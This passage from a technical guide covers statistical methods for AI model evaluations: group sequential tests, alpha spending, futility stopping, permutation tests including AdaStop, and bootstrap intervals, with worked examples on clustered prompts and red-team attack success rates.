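Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions. Of the methods they tested on small clustered datasets, only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should have. Intervals based on ordinary or clustered standard errors contained it less often. The Bayesian model had an advantage because the simulated data came from the distributions it assumed, but Bowyer and colleagues report that it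 generally did no worse than the standard methods when they changed those distributions.

A simpler correction, which removes much of the problem, is to test the prompt averages against a threshold from the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom instead of the normal distribution. For a two-sided 5% test, the threshold is then 2.01 standard errors with 50 prompts and 2.26 with ten, instead of 1.96. Using 1.96 with ten prompts gives a false positive rate of about 8%, even if the averages are normally distributed.

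In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) tested a similar correction in simulations where the clusters were people who each wrote about 30 texts. With 20 writers, intervals based on the effective sample size contained the true value 93.0% of the time. Adjusting for the number of writers as well raised this to 94.7%, close to the intended 95%. This second adjustment multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t is the threshold from the t distribution. It reduces the 91 effective trials in the 50-prompt example to about 86.

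None of these methods makes an interim analysis of only three or four prompts reliable, which is another reason to set a minimum sample size, counted in prompts or attack families.

### Dropping prompts that look settled

Some evaluators decide when to stop separately for each prompt. If the first four answers to a prompt agree, they don't run it another 16 times, and use those runs on prompts whose results are still uncertain. This saves trials, but most of the scores then come from the uncertain prompts.

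Suppose 90 of 100 attack prompts never succeed and the other ten succeed half the time, so the true attack success rate is 5%. The evaluator plans 20 runs per prompt but stops running any prompt whose first four runs all have the same result. The 90 prompts that never succeed use 360 runs. The other ten use 180 on average, of which 90 succeed. Dividing all successes by all runs gives about 17%, more than three times the true rate.

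The evaluator can fix this by calculating a success rate for each prompt and then averaging the 100 rates with equal weight, which gives 5% on average. AISI's optstop also stops prompts individually, and *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) calculates optstop's overall scores as the mean of per-prompt averages. If the prompts are a random sample from a population, the standard error is the standard deviation of those averages divided by √n, where n is the number of prompts, even when some prompts have more runs than others.

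A smaller bias can remain, because an unlucky start can end testing on a prompt too soon. Under the same rule, an attack that succeeds 20% of the time fails on its first four runs 41% of the time, and the evaluator then records a rate of zero. The average recorded rate is about 13.5%, and equal weights do not correct this. The error is dangerous for a red team because it makes the attack look less effective than it is.

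The size of the bias depends on the stopping rule. In Pilditch's nine validation runs, with ten planned repetitions per prompt, scores after early stopping differed from the full-run scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. To remove the bias completely, an evaluator can use the first few runs to decide how many more each prompt gets, always run at least one more, and calculate the score from the later runs alone.

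## Planned interim looks with adjusted thresholds

Once the evaluator has decided what counts as one observation, they can use a test that allows for early looks. A group sequential test divides the evaluation into a planned number of batches, K, with one look after each. At every look, the evaluator computes a test statistic from all the data so far and compares it with a threshold chosen before the first trial. If the statistic reaches the threshold, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis and stops. Otherwise, the evaluator runs the next batch. If the statistic does not reach a threshold at any of the K looks, the evaluation ends without a rejection.

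The method comes from medicine. Pocock (1977), in *Group Sequential Methods in Design and Analysis of Clinical-Trials*, argued that fixed-size trials were ethically unjustified when patients enrol one after another, and that testing after every patient was often impractical. Testing after each batch of patients was a compromise. Batches also suit AI evaluations, since models usually answer many prompts in parallel.

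### From running totals to thresholds

Take the opening example again, where models A and B each answer up to 1,000 freshly drawn prompts. Let N_k be the number of prompts per model finished by look k. The statistic is

Z_k = (B's success rate − A's success rate) / (standard error of that difference).

If the models are equally good and N_k is reasonably large, Z_k roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. To find the chance of a false positive over several looks, the evaluator also needs to know how the statistics from different looks are correlated.

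Let S_j be B's lead in passes at look j, and σ² the variance that each pair of prompts (one per model) adds to it. Then Z_j is S_j/(σ√N_j). At a later look k, the lead S_k is S_j plus the contribution of the new prompts, which is independent of S_j. The covariance of S_j and S_k is therefore the variance of S_j, σ²N_j. Dividing by σ√N_j and σ√N_k gives a correlation between Z_j and Z_k of √(N_j/N_k), which equals the earlier √(j/k) when all batches are the same size. SISCER's course slides on trial monitoring, *Interim Monitoring*, derive the result this way and list many tests to which it applies in large samples, including t-tests and tests of proportions. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that group sequential tests typically rely on this joint normal distribution with known correlations.

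The thresholds c_1 to c_K then have to satisfy, when the null hypothesis is true,

P(|Z_1| ≥ c_1 or |Z_2| ≥ c_2 or … or |Z_K| ≥ c_K) = alpha.

Software solves this equation by numerical integration, one look at a time. Many sets of thresholds satisfy it, because an evaluator can make early stopping easier by making late rejection harder.

### Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming thresholds

Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every look. For five looks and a two-sided 5% test, that threshold is 2.41, equivalent to a p-value of about 0.016. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts very high and falls in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the look number. The table applies both rules to the example, with looks after every 200 prompts and success rates near 60%.

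| Prompts per model | Pocock threshold | Gap needed (points) | O'Brien–Fleming threshold | Gap needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.41 | 11.8 | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| 400 | 2.41 | 8.4 | 3.23 | 11.2 |
| 600 | 2.41 | 6.8 | 2.63 | 7.5 |
| 800 | 2.41 | 5.9 | 2.28 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.41 | 5.3 | 2.04 | 4.5 |

Converted from percentage points to passes, the O'Brien–Fleming threshold is a lead of about 45 at every look, which is very large after 200 prompts but modest after 1,000. Under Pocock's rule, the necessary lead grows from about 24 passes at the first look to 53 at the last.

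Both rules belong to a family that Wang and Tsiatis described in 1987, in which the threshold at look k is a constant times k^(Φ − 0.5). Φ = 0.5 gives Pocock's thresholds, Φ = 0 gives O'Brien and Fleming's, and an evaluator can choose any value in between.

A cruder rule, Haybittle–Peto, doesn't require the joint distribution of the results across looks. The evaluator stops at an interim look only if the p-value is at most 0.001. At the final look, the threshold is alpha minus 0.001 for each interim look. The error probabilities add up to at most alpha however the looks are correlated, so the rule works with any test that gives valid p-values. The drawback is that the standard of evidence drops suddenly at the final look. A p-value of 0.002 at the fourth look doesn't stop the evaluation, but if the evidence then weakens to a p-value of 0.04 at the final look, the evaluator rejects the null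 hypothesis.

### What the looks cost

Group sequential tests need a larger maximum sample than a single test with the same power, and usually a smaller one on average when there is a real difference. With five looks and 90% power, Zhang, in *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials*, gives maximums of 1.21 times the fixed sample size for Pocock and 1.03 times for O'Brien–Fleming. The averages are 0.68 and 0.75 times the fixed size if the true difference is the one planned for. In prompts per model, for a test designed to detect a rise from 60% to 66%, this comes to roughly:

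| Design | Maximum | Average if B passes 66% | Average if the models are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single test | 1,360 | 1,360 | 1,360 |
| Pocock | 1,640 | 920 | 1,600 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 1,400 | 1,020 | 1,390 |

The last column is a good reason not to choose Pocock by default. When two models are equally good, the comparison rarely crosses any threshold, so the evaluation nearly always runs to its maximum, which is larger under Pocock. Zhang mentions that most drug trials historically found no significant difference, which is one reason trialists prefer O'Brien–Fleming. They also distrust early data, which seems sensible for AI evaluations too, since a broken scorer or misconfigured tool often shows up in the first batch. Pocock's rule can also require the evaluator to report no significant difference when the final p-value is 0.03. According to SISCER, Pocock himself recommends against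 his procedure.

Pocock thresholds make more sense when large differences are likely and the team mainly wants to find them quickly, such as when screening training checkpoints against a baseline. Zhang reports that, with five looks and 90% power, the member of the Wang–Tsiatis family that minimises the average sample size under a real effect has Φ = 0.45, which is very close to Pocock. *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) found thresholds that needed about a third fewer observations on average than O'Brien–Fleming in a five-look test, but Pocock thresholds already needed 27% fewer.

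When a benchmark has a fixed size, the extra prompts aren't available, so interim looks reduce power instead. A single test with 1,000 prompts per model has 80% power to detect the rise to 66%. With five looks at the same sample size, power falls to about 79% with O'Brien–Fleming thresholds and about 71% with Pocock thresholds.

### Looks at unplanned sizes

These thresholds are designed for a known number of equally spaced looks, but real evaluations don't always keep to a schedule. An outage might halve one batch, or a review meeting might come early. Drug trials have had the same problem. In the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which used O'Brien–Fleming thresholds, the monitoring board met on calendar dates that didn't match equal amounts of data. The trial stopped at the sixth of seven planned looks with a test statistic of 2.82, above the threshold of 2.23. Some critics objected that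 the test's assumptions hadn't been met exactly.

*Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) proposed alpha spending as a more flexible method. Before the evaluation, the evaluator fixes a function α*(t) instead of a list of thresholds. The information fraction t is usually the share of the planned maximum sample completed so far, and α*(t) is the total false positive probability allowed across all looks up to that point. It rises from 0 at the start to alpha at the end. At each look, the evaluator sets the threshold so that the probability of first crossing a threshold at that look equals the increase in α*(t) since the previous look. The calculation uses only past and present looks, so the evaluator doesn't need to know how many more there will be.

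For a one-sided test, two common choices are

- α*(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t), which gives thresholds close to O'Brien and Fleming's, and
- α*(t) = alpha × ln(1 + (e − 1)t), which gives thresholds close to Pocock's.

In the first formula, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution (not the shape parameter above) and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability alpha/2. The second function spends 62% of alpha by the halfway point.

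Suppose the evaluator uses the O'Brien–Fleming-like function with a one-sided alpha of 2.5% and a maximum of 1,000 prompts per model, and the looks happen to fall after 290, 550 and 1,000. SISCER works through these fractions for a drug trial:

| Information fraction | Alpha spent so far | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.00003 | 4.00 |
| 0.55 | 0.0025 | 2.81 |
| 1.00 | 0.025 | 1.97 |

Like the sample size, the information fraction counts finished prompts, not trials, when the target is a population of prompts.

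The timing of the looks can be unplanned, but it mustn't depend on the scores. Each threshold gives the right crossing probability averaged over all the evaluations that could have reached that look, including those with unremarkable results. If the evaluator adds a look only when the last statistic was just short of its threshold, the extra looks happen when a crossing is most likely. An extreme version is a script that checks the score after every prompt, perhaps a thousand times, but declares an official look only when the statistic would pass, so the threshold is adjusted for just one look.

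Milder violations inflate the error rate less. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, describe research in which more than doubling the frequency of looks after a strong trend had very little effect on the overall error rate, provided the spending function was a usual smooth one. Deliberately abusing a spending function, however, could double alpha. The simplest safeguard is probably to schedule looks at set times or after set numbers of finished prompts.

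### Stopping for futility

Stopping for futility means ending an evaluation early because an interim look suggests it is unlikely to reject the null hypothesis even if it runs to the end. When rejection has become impossible, statisticians call the stop curtailment.

A common way to judge futility is conditional power, the probability of an eventual rejection given the data so far and an assumed true effect. Suppose the evaluator in the five-look example uses O'Brien–Fleming thresholds and B leads by 6 passes after 600 prompts per model. B then needs to outscore A by about 39 passes over the last 400 prompts. The chance of that is about 14% if B's true pass rate is 66%, as the team hoped, and below 1% if the true gap is the one percentage point observed so far.

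The answer depends on which effect the evaluator assumes, so the plan should state that effect. *Stochastic Curtailment in Group Sequential Designs* (2004) uses a sepsis trial to illustrate difficulties with basing a stopping rule on such probabilities. Lan and DeMets thought the cutoff should vary during a trial. A strict cutoff also reduces power, because some models that are truly better do badly at first.

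The final threshold depends on whether the futility rule is binding or nonbinding, meaning the evaluator may ignore it. Suppose a one-sided 2.5% test of whether B is better has two equal batches, O'Brien–Fleming thresholds of 2.80 and 1.98, and a rule to stop for futility if Z_1 is below 1. If the rule is nonbinding, the thresholds don't change. An evaluator who follows it has a false positive rate of about 2.0%, because the rule stops a few evaluations at the first look that would otherwise have ended in a false positive.

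A binding rule uses that slack to lower the final threshold to about 1.87, which recovers some power. But an evaluator who adopts the lower threshold and then always continues when the rule requires stopping has a false positive rate of about 3.2%. Teams often want to see the full results of an evaluation they have already paid to set up, so nonbinding rules are usually safer.

### A trial on 206 vision-language models

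In the study introduced earlier, Arviv and colleagues applied the Pocock rule to AI evaluation. They used saved predictions from the Open VLM Leaderboard, which covered 206 vision-language models (models that take both images and text) and 31 benchmarks. Their experiments used six of those benchmarks, with about 14,400 examples in total, and weighted them equally in the overall score. A separate language model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored the answers. Each simulated evaluation began with 600 examples and continued in batches of 100.

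They propose six reasons to stop:

- the difference between two models is statistically significant;
- the difference lies within a margin that makes the models equivalent in practice;
- the confidence interval around one model's score is narrow enough;
- the score is confidently above or below a set threshold;
- a meaningful difference has become unlikely (futility);
- further examples would add too little precision to be worth running.

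In the best-known result, which concerns the score of a single model, stopping when the 95% interval reached ±2.5 points saved 80% of the examples. Stopping at ±3 points saved about 85%, at ±2 about 70%, and at ±1.5 about half. Stopping when the gains in precision levelled off saved 44% and made the interval only 0.132 points less precise.

For comparisons, Arviv and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs from the 50 best models. When the scores differed by more than 2 points, the test usually saved at least 60% of the examples. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically used the whole set without finding a significant difference. Allowing the test to declare two models equivalent when they were within 2 points of each other saved many of the examples in these close comparisons.

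The sequential test separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. The comparison is uneven because the sequential test could continue to all 14,400 examples when necessary. Arviv and colleagues acknowledge that their non-sequential method is more powerful at a sample size fixed in advance. Still, the result shows that 1,200 examples are often too few to separate models this close together.

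The savings were smaller in harder tasks. Ranking five models drawn from the top 15, with a 2-point equivalence margin, took 60% of the examples, and an average of 2.4 out of 20 comparisons per run were still unresolved after all the examples had been used. Checking whether a new model beat a baseline by at least 2 points took 63%. In a model-selection task, the evaluation dropped models scoring below 60 and measured the rest to within ±2 points, using 30% of the total budget. Without the cutoff it used 50%, compared with 30% for the same precision in the single-model experiment. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

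### Whether a user can stop for any reason

Arviv and colleagues write that, in principle, a user "can stop for any reason" and keep the statistical guarantees. This is true in a limited sense. An evaluator can stop at a planned look because the money has run out or the answer no longer matters. As with a nonbinding futility rule, this adds no false positives as long as the evaluator claims a difference only if it has reached the adjusted threshold.

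But the paper lists three assumptions behind the guarantee, and "any reason" doesn't cover breaking them. One is that the number of looks is fixed in advance. Going from 600 examples to 14,400 in batches of 100 allows 139 looks, and the threshold has to account for all of them (with ten looks it is already 2.56). Arviv and colleagues implemented the Pocock rule through a spending function, which relaxes this requirement somewhat, but an evaluator who reaches the planned maximum just short of significance still can't add a few more batches.

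The observations must also be independent. One of the six datasets, HallusionBench, has 1,129 questions about only 346 images. If the aim is to generalise to new images, its scores probably have the clustering problem described in the previous section, and adjusted thresholds don't correct that problem.

Weighting the datasets equally also complicates the correlations between looks. Expanding from 8,000 examples to 14,400 narrowed the interval only from 2.9 points to 2.7, because the small, noisy datasets limited the precision. The correlation between those two looks is therefore about 2.7/2.9, or 0.93, while √(N_j/N_k) gives 0.75. Using the lower value doesn't inflate false positives, since more closely correlated looks provide fewer new chances to cross a threshold, but it makes the test stricter than necessary.

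The guarantee also applies to one comparison at a time. Arviv and colleagues leave out the correction needed for testing many pairs, which they describe as a simplification, so their rankings are more likely to contain at least one false difference.

### Success rates near 0 or 1

The remaining assumption is that Z_k is close to normal, which can fail badly in red-teaming, where successes may be rare. Pocock's simulations suggested that his method can be adapted to non-normal data, but *Confidence Horizons* (2026) still treats the use of such thresholds for non-normal data with unknown variance as an open question.

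Suppose a red team wants to show that a model's attack success rate is below 1%. The null hypothesis is that the rate is at least 1%, and the team plans five looks, one after every 100 independent attacks. Pocock's threshold for a one-sided 5% test is 2.12, so the team rejects the null hypothesis when the observed rate is at least 2.12 standard errors below 1%.

At the first look, none of the 100 attacks has succeeded, so the observed rate is zero. The usual formula for its standard error, √(rate × (1 − rate)/100), also gives zero. The observed rate is then infinitely many standard errors below 1%, and the team declares the model safe. But if the true rate is exactly 1%, all 100 attacks will fail 37% of the time. The test's false positive rate is therefore at least 37%, not the intended 5%.

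Calculating the standard error from the 1% limit instead of the observed rate removes the absurdity but leaves most of alpha unused. The statistic now reaches the threshold only if all 500 attacks fail, which happens 0.7% of the time at a true rate of 1%. If the true rate is 0.1%, the test has only 61% power.

The team can do better by using exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. One valid rule is to reject after 400 attacks if none has succeeded, or after 500 if at most one has. At a true rate of 1%, the probability of rejecting is 4.4%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the power is 91%, and two evaluations in three stop after 400 attacks.

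Exact calculation is simple here because the null hypothesis sets the rate at 1%. If the null hypothesis is instead that two models have equal success rates, it doesn't specify the shared rate. Evaluators can then get thresholds by reshuffling the models' labels, which doesn't require assuming a rate or a normal distribution.

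## Permutation tests at each interim look

A permutation test computes its threshold from the observed scores. Suppose models A and B each try five freshly drawn tasks, and A solves one while B solves all five. The evaluator pools the ten scores, ignores which model produced which, and lists all 252 ways of giving five scores to each model. The gap between the models is at least as large as the observed gap in 12 of them, so the p-value is 12/252, or 4.8%.

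### Why a single test is exact

If A and B behave identically, their labels are exchangeable, so given the ten scores, each of the 252 labellings was equally likely to be the real one. The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when the real labelling is among the most extreme 5%, which happens at most 5% of the time if the null is true. Statisticians call this test exact because the guarantee holds at any sample size.

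Larger evaluations have too many labellings to list, so evaluators usually draw several thousand at random. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, describe two ways this sampling can lose the guarantee.

Leaving the real labelling out of the count can inflate false positives. If the p-value is the share of random shuffles that match or beat the real gap, it can be zero. With 100 random shuffles and two identical models, the real gap beats every shuffle about 1% of the time. An evaluator who uses a threshold of 0.001, as Haybittle–Peto does at interim looks, would have about ten times the intended false positive rate. Counting the real labelling as one of the shuffles makes the smallest possible p-value 1/101, which is above that threshold.

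The other mistake is to use only shuffles that look fair, such as "balanced" shuffles, which give each new group exactly half of A's scores and half of B's. Balanced shuffles tend to cancel whatever gap the data contain, so the observed gap looks too extreme by comparison. The permitted shuffles have to form a mathematical group, meaning that the set includes leaving the data unchanged, a way to undo every shuffle, and the result of doing any two shuffles in a row.

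### What changes at the second look

A permutation test's false positive guarantee holds when the sample size doesn't depend on the data. Koning (2023) points out in *Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values* that the guarantee doesn't extend to a sample size chosen by a stopping rule. In large samples, repeating a 5% permutation test at each look inflates the false positive rate as much as repeating an ordinary significance test.

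As well as stricter thresholds, the test needs a different list of labellings. Reshuffling all the data at the second look produces some labellings in which the first batch is extreme enough to have stopped the evaluation at the first look. The evaluation continued, so none of those can be the real one, and the labellings are no longer equally likely.

The evaluator can fix this as follows:

1. Before the first trial, divide alpha into shares a₁, a₂, …, one for each look.
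2. After the first batch, shuffle the labels within it. Set the threshold so that at most a share a₁ of the shuffles reaches it.
3. After the second batch, combine each shuffle of the first batch with a shuffle of the second, without moving scores between batches. Each combination is an alternative history of the evaluation, including what the first look would have found.
4. Cross out the histories that would have stopped at the first look. Set the second threshold so that the remaining histories that reach it make up at most a₂ of all the histories, including those crossed out.
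5. Do the same at each later look.

If the models are identical, the real history is a random draw from the full list. The evaluation therefore stops at the first look with probability at most a₁, at the second with probability at most a₂, and so on. It can stop only once, so the total probability of stopping is the sum of these probabilities, which is at most alpha.

The evaluator doesn't need a formula for the correlation between looks. *A studentized permutation test in group sequential designs* (Xu, Mütze and colleagues, 2024) proves that shuffling within batches reproduces the usual correlation in large samples. Shuffling this way also accounts for a batch that was harder for both models, since every shuffled history contains that batch, but it doesn't account for a change that affects only one model.

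### AdaStop

*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool based on this method for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. In the paper, an agent is a learning program with fixed settings. Each run trains the agent again from a new random starting point, produces one score, and can take days. Of 18 papers at a 2022 conference that used a popular set of simulated robot tasks, 11 compared agents using only three to five runs per agent.

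The user chooses the number of runs per agent in each batch (N), the number of looks (K) and alpha. For two agents, the statistic after k batches is

T_k = |(total of A's scores so far) − (total of B's scores so far)|.

AdaStop calculates the same quantity for each alternative history and sets the boundary by the procedure above, allotting alpha/K to each look. If so few p-values are possible that a look can't use its whole share, the remainder carries over to the next look. When there are too many histories to list, AdaStop draws 10,000 at random, although fewer are often enough to decide a test.

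With four agents there are six pairs to compare, and each comparison could produce a false positive. The probability of at least one is the family-wise error rate. The simplest way to limit it is to divide alpha by the number of pairs, but this is often stricter than necessary. AdaStop uses a step-down procedure instead. At each look, it finds the largest gap among the undecided pairs and compares it with the largest gap in each alternative history. If the observed gap exceeds the boundary, AdaStop declares that pair different, removes it, and recalculates the boundary for the remaining pairs. It repeats this until the largest remaining gap does not exceed the boundary, and then the agents run another batch. Pairs still undecided after the last look count as showing no difference.

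According to Mathieu and colleagues' main theorem, the family-wise error rate is at most alpha, whichever pairs of agents are truly identical. For two agents, the proof is essentially the argument above. For three or more, it also assumes that shuffling each pair separately leaves the joint distribution of all the gaps unchanged, which can't be exactly right. The largest gap between three agents' real totals always equals the sum of the other two gaps, but this doesn't have to hold when each pair is shuffled separately. The practical effect of this flaw may be small. In 5,000 simulated comparisons of ten agents, AdaStop declared two identical agents different only 1.8% of the time.

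### How much AdaStop saves

Mathieu and colleagues tested the tool on stored scores from two agents, SAC and TD3, that had learned a simulated running task. Colas and colleagues had earlier analyzed these scores and found that three fixed-size tests, including a t-test and a bootstrap test, each needed 15 runs per agent for 80% power.

| Design | Maximum runs per agent | Average runs per agent | Power |
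|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size tests | 15 | 15 | 80% |
| AdaStop, 3 batches of 5 | 15 | 11.0 | 69% |
| AdaStop, 5 batches of 4 | 20 | 12.1 | 82% |
| AdaStop, 6 batches of 5 | 30 | 14.5 | 88% |

Mathieu and colleagues highlight the third row, which shows a saving of about a fifth. That saving requires allowing up to 20 runs, because AdaStop has less power than the fixed tests when both stop at 15. As with other group sequential tests, the saving applies only to agents that really differ. Mathieu and colleagues also advise a maximum of at least 30 runs per agent, which would bring the average number of runs close to that of the fixed design, though with more power.

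Very small batches can make it impossible to stop at the first look, whatever the scores are. With four runs per agent, there are only 35 ways to split the scores into two groups, ignoring which group is which. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/35, or 2.9%, but AdaStop needs a p-value of 1% or less to stop at the first of five looks. With five runs per agent, there are 126 splits, so the p-value can be as low as 0.8% and AdaStop can stop. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) includes an extreme case, a check with only six possible relabellings, which can't give a p-value below 0.167.

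### Equal means but different distributions

AdaStop's theorem concerns whether two agents have the same distribution of scores. Evaluators usually care about the mean, and two agents can have equal means but different distributions.

Mathieu and colleagues simulated AdaStop comparing two agents that both had a mean score of zero, with five looks, five runs per agent in each batch, and an alpha of 5%. One agent's scores were always close to zero, while the other's fell into two equally common clusters, one above zero and one below. AdaStop declared the agents different up to 9.5% of the time. That rate reached 20% in a harder case, where the second agent scored slightly below zero in 90% of runs and far above it in the other 10%.

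The distributions did differ, so these results are consistent with the theorem. But they are false positives for anyone who reads a rejection as a difference in means. In the harder case, 59% of first batches contain none of the second agent's rare high scores. The second agent's five scores in those batches tend to be lower than the first agent's, and the test may stop before a high one appears. Early looks probably make this problem worse.

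When two agents have equal numbers of runs, the excess shrinks as the batches grow, and Mathieu and colleagues prove that the false positive rate for equal means approaches alpha. With unequal numbers, it may never approach alpha. *Prepivoted permutation tests* (2021) notes that shuffling a difference in means doesn't generally give a valid test of equal means, even with unlimited data. For example, suppose A has 100 runs and B has 400, with equal means, but A's scores have four times the variance of B's. Shuffling underestimates the standard error of the difference by about a third. A 5% test will then falsely reject about 18% of the time, and increasing both sample sizes in proportion doesn't help.

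An evaluator can reduce this problem by studentizing the gap, which means dividing it by its standard error, recalculated for every shuffle. According to *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013), the test stays exact when the distributions are identical and becomes approximately right in large samples when they aren't. Xu and colleagues extended it to interim looks by shuffling within batches and using a spending function. In their simulations, with as few as five observations per group in each batch, it controlled false positives much better than thresholds based on the normal distribution. It could still fail when both the group sizes and the variances were unequal, so it is safest to give each model the same number of trials in every batch.

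This difficulty does not arise for independent pass-or-fail scores. Bowyer and colleagues note that the mean of such a score determines its variance. The mean also determines the whole distribution, so two models with equal success rates have identical score distributions, and the permutation test is an exact test of equal rates.

This no longer holds when each prompt has several runs. Suppose model A always passes half the prompts and always fails the rest, while model B passes every prompt half the time. Both have a success rate of 50%, but over ten runs A's prompt averages are all 0 or 1, and B's are mostly close to 0.5.

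### Matching the shuffle to the design

The evaluator should shuffle only what the null hypothesis makes interchangeable. For comparisons between two models, this gives four common cases:

| Design | What to shuffle within each batch |
|---|---|
| Each model gets its own prompts, with one trial per prompt | The model labels on the trials |
| Both models answer the same prompts once | The two labels on each prompt |
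| Both models answer the same prompts several times | The two labels on each prompt, after averaging the repetitions |
| The prompts come from shared passages, templates or attack families | The two labels on each whole group of prompts |

When a model answers each prompt several times, a permutation test can sometimes shuffle individual answers instead of whole prompts. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) tests whether altering a prompt changes a model's output. It draws several independent outputs from each version, pools them and shuffles the prompt-version labels. This is valid because the null hypothesis concerns only those two prompts, but the result doesn't generalize to other prompts.

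With more than two models, the shuffle should still account for differences in difficulty. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks language models by the performance of their code, shuffles the model labels on solutions only within each cell of its design. Shuffling across cells would add noise to the shuffled results because the cells differ.

Swapping the two models' labels on one prompt flips the sign of the difference between their scores. If the models are interchangeable on that prompt, a difference of +0.3 is as likely as −0.3. With n prompts there are 2ⁿ patterns of signs, all equally likely under the null hypothesis. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (2019) traces this sign-flip test to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1935. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses random sign flips to detect a loss of quality when the scores aren't simply pass or fail.

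When prompts come in related groups, the test flips all the signs in a group together. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 136 software deployment tasks from 14 families, whose variants share structure. The test flips whole families, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 patterns, because flipping the 136 signs separately would treat every variant as independent evidence. Gemini-3.6-Flash completed 75.0% of the tasks and Claude-Sonnet-5 completed 72.8%, but the test didn't support a difference (p = 0.59). It did support Gemini-3.6-Flash's lead over a smaller Gemini model (p = 0.0015).

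How the evaluator assigned the labels can also matter. Drug trials often restrict randomisation to keep the treatment groups balanced, and *Sequential monitoring with conditional randomization tests* (2012) develops interim tests for these trials based on the assignment procedure actually used.

### A paired example with two looks

Suppose models A and B answer the same randomly drawn prompts once each, and every answer passes or fails. If both models pass a prompt or both fail it, the difference is zero and flipping its sign changes nothing, so only the prompts on which the models differ provide evidence. If the success rates are equal, each of these prompts is as likely to favour A as B.

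This is McNemar's exact test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare two models on Yiddish text. The paper's test counts individual tokens, but tokens from the same sentence may tend to be right or wrong together, so flipping whole sentences would be safer.

The evaluator plans two looks with a two-sided alpha of 5%, of which the first may use 1%. The strongest possible result is that one model wins every differing prompt. Two of the 2ⁿ sign patterns are that extreme, one for each model, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/2ⁿ:

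| Prompts on which the models differ | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.008 |

The first look can reject the null hypothesis only if the models differ on at least eight prompts. With eight to 11 differing prompts, all of them must favour the same model. With 12, one can favour the other model. If the models differ on a fifth of prompts, it takes about 40 prompts on average to find eight that differ, so a look after 20 almost certainly couldn't reject the null hypothesis.

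The evaluator can schedule looks by the number of differing prompts, because that number doesn't reveal which model is ahead. The minimum of eight also applies to whole groups of prompts, so a test after seven of the 14 families in FDE-Bench could never reject at 0.01.

Suppose the models differ on eight prompts at the first look, and B wins six of them. The evaluation continues, and by the second look they have differed on 25 prompts, of which B has won 18. One model wins at least 18 in 4.33% of the 2²⁵ sign patterns. The first look already used 0.78 percentage points of alpha, so the total is 5.11%, just over the limit.

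But in some of those patterns, one model won all of the first eight, so the evaluation would already have stopped. Excluding these leaves 4.08%, for a total of 4.86%, and the evaluator can reject the null hypothesis. Without the exclusion, B would have needed 19 wins. A single test planned for 25 differing prompts would also have required 18, so in this case the early look did not raise the number of wins needed.

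### What the bootstrap offers instead

Permutation tests are best suited to testing the claim that two models are interchangeable. The bootstrap can address many other claims. To use it, the evaluator treats the sample as if it were the population, draws a new sample of the same size from it with replacement, and recalculates the result. After perhaps 10,000 resamples, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

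The result can be almost any quantity, such as the ratio of two attack success rates. The interval can also show whether B is better than A by more than two points. *PerfArena* uses the bootstrap to test all 78 pairs of models in its ranking, recalculating the ranking for each of 10,000 resamples. The tests have little power on one of its problem sets, which has only 10 problems.

The bootstrap's guarantee is only approximate because it resamples from the sample, not the population. If all 100 attacks fail, every resample also contains 100 failures, so the interval has zero width, as it does with the usual standard error. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with 100 questions or fewer, bootstrap intervals contained the true success rate less often than they should have. Mathieu and colleagues list the bootstrap as having only a large-sample guarantee even when the two distributions are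 identical, a case in which the permutation test is exact.

When an evaluation runs each prompt several times, or asks several versions of the same question, the evaluator should resample whole prompts or questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases and calls it the standard remedy for clustered data. Each draw of a prompt includes all its runs, and both models' answers if the evaluation compares two models.

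Resampling all the trials separately would make the standard error too small, because it treats them as independent. Resampling whole prompts and then the runs within each one would count the runs' randomness twice.

Resampling can't make up for having too few prompts. With ten prompts and roughly normal prompt averages, the bootstrap interval is about 18% narrower than one based on the t distribution, so it misses the true value about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

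Bootstrap intervals are also vulnerable to peeking, because each interval describes the uncertainty at one sample size and doesn't account for earlier looks. Stopping when a 95% interval first excludes zero inflates false positives as much as stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, and more in small samples. Drawing a million resamples instead of 10,000 doesn't correct this inflation.

The evaluator can widen the intervals to match a group sequential threshold. Pocock's rule with five looks requires 98.4% intervals. O'Brien and Fleming's first threshold is much harder to use, because only about one resample in 400,000 should fall beyond each end of the interval. A set of 10,000 resamples almost never includes one that extreme, and the first look has the least data for estimating such rare results. An evaluator using the bootstrap with early stopping should take the first look only after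 a fairly large number of prompts.

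## Ending the permutation computation early

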